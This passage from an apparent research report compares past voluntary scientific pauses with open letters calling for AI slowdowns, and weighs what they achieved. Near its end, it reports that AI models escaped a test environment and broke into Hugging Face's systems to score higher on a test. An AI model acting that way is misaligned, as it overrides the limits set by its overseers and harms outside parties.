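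Columbia then released its papers, and the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission produces. Their article led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart says the plan had come "within an inch of success". Joliot-Curie's choice could decide the outcome because Szilard had won over most of the others he needed and the plan could not work without the Paris team.

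Szilard tried again in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. He withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors. At his urging, Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Publishing Fermi's result might have corrected their mistake, so keeping this one measurement secret may have mattered a great deal.

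In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without realizing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him fission papers before printing them. With the German army overrunning France, the editors agreed. Within a few weeks Breit and his colleagues controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government. According to a review in the magazine Inference, researchers reported the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review* after December 1940, but the details did not appear until after the war.

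Only a few journals mattered, so Breit could see at once whether physicists were complying. The delay mainly hurt young scientists, who needed publications to build their reputations. Szilard suggested paying them compensation, and Breit promised to publish their papers eventually with the original dates.

*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, notes that people often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. It introduces a study of whether that story is true. Secrecy about fission research may have hindered Germany, but it did not restrain the development of nuclear weapons. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the American government to set up a committee to support fission research, and the United States had atomic bombs by 1945.

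### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, he asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to give secrets to the Soviets. They conceded that the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

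According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. A few other physicists refused to work on the bomb at all, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. It could hardly have inspired others to leave either, since officials had threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the reason, as he told a correspondent who wrote about him in The New York Review of Books.

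Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about building the bomb. Among those who did, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether it would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*), adds a caution about Rotblat's own motives, calling the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the account he gave forty years later, though "no less noble".

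Joseph Rotblat had more influence after the war, when he moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s he used an analysis of radioactive dust from a Japanese fishing boat to show that an American hydrogen bomb was far more powerful than he had told the public on television. He published this despite official opposition. He signed Bertrand Russell and Einstein's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons and became a leading organiser of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a reviewer counts him among the few scientists who influenced what governments did about disarmament.

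It is hard to say how much of this Rotblat owed to leaving Los Alamos. Some of the physicists he met at Pugwash had also worked on the Manhattan Project, so a scientist didn't have to leave early to campaign later. His departure may have given him moral authority, but he also spent four decades organising.

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined other DNA to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer, producing what is called recombinant DNA. The obvious next experiment was to put the molecule into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, warned Berg that this could be dangerous, and Berg postponed the experiment. At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a method that made recombinant DNA much easier to produce. Scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine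 the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

The result was Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter with eleven signers. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins they did not already make
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

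The signers admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who complied could expect the question to come up again within months.

Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have complied. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to draw lessons for AI, attributes this largely to informal social pressure. Several of the signers had developed the technique and were giving up experiments of their own. The signers kept the list of banned experiments short, partly to make it easier to accept. Grace also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that agreement was easier because the field was small. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we can say only that no violation is known. But academic biologists have little use for results they cannot publish, and publishing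 a banned experiment would have exposed them.

European scientists had a reason to break the moratorium. Some suspected that the Americans would go on exploring the technique while the moratorium kept everyone else out, according to an interview quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). But the signers had prepared scientists for the letter by describing it at meetings in Belgium and the United States before it appeared. Berg later brought Europeans into the planning of the international meeting.

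About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules, though they kept a ban on a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The required precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withdraw money from anyone who ignored the rules.

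Commercial interest in the technique appeared during the moratorium. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on it on behalf of Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed Berg's letter (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The next year, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the clones after discovering the breach. It became public through a rumour. But Grace found that companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did.

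Asilomar is famous, but its precautions averted little harm because the hazards turned out to be close to non-existent. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that the model of self-government it left behind has bred public distrust. At the opening session, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of military uses. Grace is unsure whether the scientists would have accepted a much longer halt if the research had looked more dangerous, because many of them wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation.

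The rules may even have helped the technology to spread. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there. According to Grace, Berg believed that people lost interest in banning the research once it promised to make money. The moratorium is good evidence that scientists can wait while they work out precautions, but much weaker evidence about whether they would abandon a profitable technology.

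### Bird flu, 2012

Separate groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a deadly pandemic. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to allow international discussion. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, reports that Fouchier and Kawaoka promoted the pause together with Paul Keim, chairman of the US government's biosecurity advisory board.

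The scientists extended their pause on H5N1 transmission research to a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka noted in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that experts had by then reviewed the safety of the work. A Dutch commission considered the original laboratory conditions adequate, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level of containment. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that in January 2013 forty of the scientists called for work to resume in countries that had dealt with the safety questions.

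The researchers who proposed this pause were also the people best placed to break it. They had already completed the experiments that caused the alarm, so they gave up a year of further work rather than the main discovery. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) describes a public outcry before the pause, and without a pause the researchers might have faced stricter controls. The delay is therefore hard to credit entirely to their voluntary decision.

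### Gene-edited babies

Germline editing changes DNA in a way that children inherit. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 agreed unanimously that creating genetically modified children would be "irresponsible" unless scientists knew it was safe, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Some of the scientists who called for restraint had also led the debate in the 1970s, and *Trust in Science* (2017) notes that they presented Asilomar as the precedent.

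But the summit produced a statement of principle, and He Jiankui had not joined any pact that his experiment would have broken. CRISPR, the editing tool he used, was cheap and widely available, and outsiders could not easily see his work before he announced the births. The statement may have deterred other scientists, but nobody can count the experiments that people decided not to do.

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, March 2019) called for a global moratorium and an international framework. Its 18 authors included Berg and two leading developers of CRISPR. They suggested that five years might be appropriate, and wanted nations to commit voluntarily rather than leave the decision to individual scientists. The field was divided. Jennifer Doudna, another pioneer of CRISPR, criticised the proposal, while *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, from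 The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, defended it.

### Why some attempts held

| Case | Who had to comply | Commercial stakes | Role of funders | Ease of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | A few laboratories and journals | Low, though the French hoped for nuclear power | The French feared losing support if others published first | Easy, since a breach was a publication | Collapsed in weeks |
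| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Low | The government left it to the physicists | Easy, since editors referred papers to Breit | Held into the war |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field worldwide | Low at first, then rising fast | The NIH could enforce the later guidelines | Fairly easy, since academics publish | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules |
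| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen influenza researchers | Low | Governments reviewed the safety of the work | Fairly easy in a small field | Held for a year |
| Germline editing, 2015 | Any capable laboratory or clinic | Potentially high, in fertility treatment | No funder controlled the field | Hard before a birth | He Jiankui ignored it by 2018 |

The number of actors matters so much because a single defector could defeat most of these efforts. One article can reveal a secret, and one laboratory can release a dangerous organism. If each of n groups complies with probability p, and they decide independently, then:

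chance that all comply = pⁿ

If each group has a 95 percent chance of complying and decides independently, three groups will all comply 86 percent of the time, but a hundred groups will do so less than 1 percent of the time. In reality, groups influence each other's decisions. Berg's colleagues were more willing to wait because he was waiting, while Fermi saw no point in secrecy once the French had published.

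However, small numbers were not enough for physicists to reach an agreement in 1939. A similar group did agree in 1940, and the main changes were the war and Breit's control over publication. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier. The two voluntary halts in biology also required less of researchers, who paused only particular experiments for a short time and could expect to resume once they had agreed on precautions.

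### How well the comparison fits AI

Restraint is easier because very few companies can train frontier models. Their leaders could meet in one room, as a few physicists did in 1939, without having to persuade every laboratory in the world. If a pause needs five companies and each independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 77 percent.

The money at stake could greatly lower that probability. If it were 70 percent per company, the chance that all five comply would fall to 17 percent. The NIH could make safety a condition of its grants because it did not need to profit from recombinant DNA. Investors in AI companies expect a return, so they are more likely to press for speed, unless they come to see an accident as a threat to their money. According to Grace's summary of his views, Rees suspects that commercial pressure and stronger competition would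 make another voluntary consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach.

Another obstacle is secrecy, because a company that stops training cannot easily tell whether its rivals have stopped too. Biologists in 1974 wanted to publish, so their colleagues would eventually have learned of a forbidden experiment. An AI company, however, can train a model for months and use it internally without telling anyone outside. Outsiders can see large data centres, but not which models are running inside them.

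The signers also differed in how much they controlled. Berg and Fouchier could stop their own experiments the same day. An engineer at an AI company who signs a letter controls only her own work, as Rotblat did, and open letters about AI have mostly asked executives or governments to act. An executive who signed would be in a position closer to Berg's, but might still misjudge the danger of their own work. According to Grace, Berg and two other signers or organisers from the Asilomar period remarked that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

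A pause in AI also lacks an obvious end. The biologists could design weakened bacteria and safer laboratories, then return to work. AI researchers do not agree on what tests or safeguards would justify resuming, so a company joining a pause cannot know whether it will be stopping for two months or ten years.

Ord (2022), who studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about other technologies, warns against assuming they will follow the same course, since events might have gone differently even the first time. Four cases are not enough to estimate the probability that AI companies would keep an agreement. They do suggest problems a proposal would have to address, and Joliot-Curie's refusal is the most useful example. An AI executive could object today, as he did, that rivals will not keep the pact, the money will go to whoever moves first, and the knowledge will spread anyway.

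## What have open letters about AI changed?

The four best-known open letters about AI appeared between March 2023 and July 2026, and all of them drew attention. The latest also showed that senior staff at rival companies share many of their critics' worries. There is much less evidence that any of the letters changed what a company or government did.

### The pause letter, March 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories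 could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. About 2,000 people had signed when TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* appeared days after the launch. The total passed 30,000 by September 2023 and stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first six months. Pranksters added some fake names early on, before the institute had a proper check in place.

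In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained how it expected the letter to work. It believed the companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. A public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure, and they could use the six months to agree on safer ways to proceed.

No laboratory carried out the six-month pause that the letter requested. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. When the six months ran out, Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down.

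The institute nevertheless credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened since. Most of those developments had other causes that predated the letter.

| Claimed effect | What the timing shows | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Press attention | Heavy coverage within days, much of it about the letter itself | ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a leading news story |
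| Public concern | Polls after the letter found wide concern and support for a slowdown | Millions of people had begun using ChatGPT |
| A stricter draft of the EU's AI law | The change came after the letter | The draft law was years old, and legislators already expected to pass it in 2023 |
| Hearings in Congress | Senator Gary Peters held one on AI risks earlier in March, before the letter | Fast progress in AI, and Congress's existing interest |
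| White House meetings | They came after the letter | The White House had published a blueprint for AI rights in 2022 |
| A UNESCO appeal to governments | It came in the same week, and the institute says UNESCO used the letter to make it | UNESCO was promoting principles it already had |

The claim about press attention is the best supported, because journalists wrote about the letter by name. The claim about public opinion is hard to assess unless pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the letter. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed it, said he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and he found the public's concern "mindblowing". But a poll that found people worried in the summer of 2023 doesn't show whether they had heard about the letter or had simply tried ChatGPT.

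Government officials hardly reacted at first. According to TechTarget, neither the White House nor most legislators acknowledged the letter until a reporter raised it at a press briefing, and the press secretary then pointed to work already under way. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, disagreed with the letter's premise that AI needed a fundamentally new system of governance, and thought existing efforts mainly needed upgrading. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, thought the letter might even do harm by shifting the policy debate from how to make AI safe to how to stop it.

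The letter may have had a slower effect. A legislator who ignored it in March may have been more willing to hold a hearing in May because colleagues and constituents were talking about it. But some of the signers were unimpressed. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained in September 2023 of "a lot of talk" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Six months later, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the letter had "sparked a global debate", which is a more modest result than a pause and easier to defend.

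### One sentence about extinction, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not request a pause. The center, a research nonprofit, wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts held them.

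The sentence was so general that it attracted people who would never have signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI. Meta's executives did not, according to the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing 'Risk of Extinction From AI'* reported more than 300 signers on the day. This time the center confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

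The statement certainly changed what a chief executive could say in public about his own product, but its effect on what the companies did is harder to find. All three went on to train far more powerful models. This broke no promise, because calling something a "global priority" does not commit anyone to a particular step. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, but the statement can't have first brought AI to the British prime minister's attention, because he had met the three chief executives to discuss it six days before the statement came out.

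### A call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. This is a much larger demand than a six-month pause, because the ban has no fixed end date and the public would have something close to a veto over lifting it.

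The institute sought signers well outside AI research and titled its press release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Signers included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The institute's pages give different signature totals. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of its open letters showed 134,015 in August.

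No government has enacted the prohibition the letter called for, and companies still pursue superintelligence openly. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to deliver it to billions of people. The letter did show that a ban has supporters on both the American left and right. That support may not be enough to produce a law, because companies would lobby against a ban, and they stand to lose far more from one than a public figure risks by signing.

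### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

In the fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of frontier developers asked the American government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Pacing here means controlling the speed of frontier development, which could include stopping it. The signers worried that AI systems might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

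The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 267 (about 24 percent) were anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave a total of 1,324 on 2 August. On the first evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced Trask's figures.

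| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of all signatures | Signers as a share of staff, that evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not estimated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not estimated |

Google's percentage overstates the share of the whole company that signed, because Trask divided the number of Google signers by about 10,000, roughly the size of its AI division. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been on holiday or afraid of their managers, so the percentages do not measure how many staff share the signers' view.

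Senior people signed at a much higher rate. The senior signatories included Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta's AI laboratory (Shengjia Zhao) and the start-up Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report, carried by ABC7 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

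The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone else was slowing down too, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

The signatories gave several reasons for stopping short of a pause. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but that nobody could safely invent during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI,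 and wanted time to design something better. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every future he could see without a negotiated near-term slowdown. All four could sign the same request because preparing a way to slow AI makes sense whether one expects to use it next year or hopes never to need it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, told his readers that the statement was progress but that its writers were "softpedaling". He wanted them to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi pointed out in reply that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. The milder wording also left some signers unsure what they had agreed to. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the statement but said that people needed "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

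### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This objection is unfair to most of the signers, since a recruiter or research engineer at Google cannot stop Google, but it is fair to Amodei, who could at least propose a halt at Anthropic.

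The signers answer that every company faces "intense competitive pressure", so one that stops will fall behind while the others carry on. It is hard to say whether one company halting alone would make the world safer. But a chief executive has other options between racing and stopping, such as publishing how much the company's models are speeding up its research, or negotiating a draft agreement with rivals. Schulman wrote in his comment that he would like laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Sinofsky's objection is strongest here, because the letter did not commit them to doing so.

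The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signers wanted an international effort partly for this reason, so his question is really about whether such an effort is achievable. Other critics suspected the leading companies of using safety to keep out new competitors. A slowdown could well have that effect even if the signers didn't intend it, and a few of them worried that it would. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposes rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

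On the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg complained that the other laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although his own chief scientist had just signed it. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes him asking whether AI will belong to "a few institutions" or to everyone.

He set out the argument in full on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and delaying American releases by a single month could let foreign models race ahead. He also argued that safety comes from a balance of power, with many people's AI systems checking one another. He thinks the most dangerous situation is a few laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

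That is a good argument against a rule that delays only public releases. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the letter, also warned in his comment that such a rule could push the most advanced systems into private use without slowing their development. It is a weaker argument against pacing the automated research itself, which happens inside the companies. Zuckerberg even accepts that if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, laboratories "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". They would need a way to do that, which is close to what the signers requested.

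### How a letter can work

A letter can tell outsiders what experts think. How much they learn depends on how likely the letter would have been if the experts were not worried. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most senior AI researchers fear losing control of AI. If they do, she expects a letter like "Pacing the Frontier" to appear with a probability of 60 percent, and if they don't, 20 percent. When it appears, her estimate should rise to

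(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 percent

Now suppose any determined campaigner could collect enough names for a letter, so that there was a 50 percent chance of one appearing even if most experts were calm. Her estimate would then rise only to about 55 percent. For this reason, she may learn more from 1,134 signatures from a few companies than from 31,810 from the general public. Staff who warn about their own employers' products also have something to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who studies how AI might develop, became substantially more optimistic about humanity choosing a careful path, "largely in response" to the letter.

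The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement both said they wanted to create "common knowledge", and Schulman used the same phrase about the 2026 letter. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Knowing what others know matters to people who will act only if others do too.

Three researchers might all privately favour a slowdown, but each will say so at work only if she expects the other two to join her. Each assumes the others are content, so all three keep quiet. If a pollster privately tells each of them that all three agree, each learns the others' opinion but not whether they got the same message, so she may still expect them to stay silent. If all three instead sign one public page, each can see that the others know too, and they no longer have that reason to keep quiet.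 Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for this on a larger scale. He wrote that once people in China, America and the various laboratories see that the rest also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible".

An anonymous signature contributes less than a named one, because a worried engineer learns from it that one more colleague at OpenAI agrees with her, but not whom she could talk to.

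Common knowledge also doesn't help if the parties want different things. Suppose each of two companies values a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 1, and slowing alone at 0. If racing ahead while the other slows is worth 2, a company that trusts its rival to slow will prefer to slow too, and learning about each other's preferences may be enough. If racing ahead is worth 4, each company will race whatever it believes about the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this second case. The companies would then need inspections and penalties, and common knowledge among their staff would at most help create demand for them.

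Letters can also make it safer for politicians to propose slowing AI. A legislator who does so risks looking foolish or hostile to business, but less so if she can cite the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One reader of thezvi's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, wrote that officials know they don't understand which issues matter, so credible public signals let them take "a much wider variety of actions". The comment is anonymous but plausible. Congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, quickly linked the 2026 letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill.

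Finally, signing can commit the signer. An executive who has publicly asked for the means to slow down will look dishonest if he later lobbies against them, and his staff can remind him of what he signed. The commitment is stronger when a letter contains specific promises, but the AI letters contain almost none. Berg's co-signers, by contrast, named the experiments they would defer, so anyone could have checked whether they kept their word.

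### How a letter can fail

Sometimes nobody can grant an open letter's request. The pause letter was addressed to all laboratories and required all key actors to take part, so no company could comply alone, and each could blame the others. The extinction statement was not addressed to anyone. "Pacing the Frontier" is better designed in this respect, since the American government can fund research on verification or start talks without waiting for anyone else. But the Trump administration had long argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Another of thezvi's readers thought that employees' letters succeed when they are used to put pressure on the employees' own management, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023. This reader expected "Pacing the Frontier" to fail because it was aimed at national policy.

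Signing a letter may also require so little of the signers that readers learn nothing from it. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. OpenAI endorsed the pacing letter and also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026 whose signers wanted the government to leave alone open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison counted 235 companies that backed it. A company can consistently hold both positions, but they are in tension because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A legislator who received both letters would have trouble telling which one OpenAI would spend money to defend.

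Signing a letter might even replace more useful action. An engineer who has signed may feel she has done her part and put off raising a specific safety problem with her manager. Signing could also lead to more action if it introduces her to colleagues who later act together. Nobody seems to have measured either effect among AI researchers. A study could follow signers and similar non-signers for a few years and compare how often they refuse work, report problems or resign, though people who sign were probably already more inclined to do these things.

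### What would show that a letter caused a change?

The best evidence would be a decision-maker's record of why they changed a known plan, such as board minutes, a senator's emails or testimony under oath. Almost no such evidence exists for any of the four letters. The closest example is UNESCO's use of the pause letter in 2023, which led only to an appeal for governments to act faster.

A company's endorsement of an open letter may not be an effect of the letter. The day after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. He also said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development. So OpenAI's endorsement partly reflects a position the company had already shared with the letter's drafters.

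Politicians' use of the word "pacing" is also weak evidence of the July 2026 letter's influence, because they could have picked it up elsewhere. Anthropic had published research in June arguing that the world lacked tools to "deliberately pace" AI progress, and Altman used the word in a podcast on the day of the letter.

Timing is the biggest obstacle to working out what the 2026 letter changed. On 21 July, a week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to score higher on a test. By Altman's account, the break-in, not the letter, forced OpenAI to pause some of its training. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems to a major AI bill, a proposal that *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER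 Act* (Kelley, 2026) ties to the Hugging Face incident. In September, House members from both parties wrote to their leaders urging them to act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) quotes them on responding to "these warning shots", a phrase that describes the break-in much better than the open letter.

Some of the government's work also began before both events. In June, Trump signed an order requiring a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The government finished the framework on schedule, at most four days after the letter, and would presumably have done so without it.

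The break-in and the letter may well have worked together. The incident gave legislators a reason to worry, and the signatures made it harder for anyone to dismiss the worry as ignorance. If so, there is no clear answer to which of the two caused a bill, as with Ann, Ben and the organiser, who needed one another. Someone planning the next letter could still make its effect easier to trace by asking a few dozen legislators and company managers what they intend to do about AI, publishing the letter, and asking the same people again a month later.

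## What can one employee or researcher achieve by leaving, refusing, speaking out or staying?

An engineer who signs an open letter usually keeps her job and some access to information about what her company is doing. She can lose both through other forms of dissent. The economist Albert Hirschman described the basic choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining, arguing or protesting (voice). Loyalty makes people delay leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

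| Option | Exit or voice | What the employee risks or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Resign quietly | Exit | Salary, access, shares not yet earned |
| Resign and say why | Exit, then voice from outside | The same, and perhaps later jobs in the industry |
| Refuse a task | Voice, with exit from one project | Standing with managers |
| Report a danger | Voice | Promotion, sometimes the job |
| Organise colleagues | Voice, stronger if the group might leave | Standing with managers, sometimes the job |
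| Protest from outside | Voice without membership | Time, and in extreme cases health |
| Stay and do safety work | Loyalty, with voice where possible | Some freedom to criticise |

Hirschman noticed that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the people most likely to complain. An AI company that loses its most worried researchers may become less careful. He also pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose output affects everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by what it builds, so she has a reason to keep arguing after she leaves.

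### What organised staff have won

Google's staff won a clear concession in 2018 over the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April more than 3,100 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". The number of signatures eventually reached about 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

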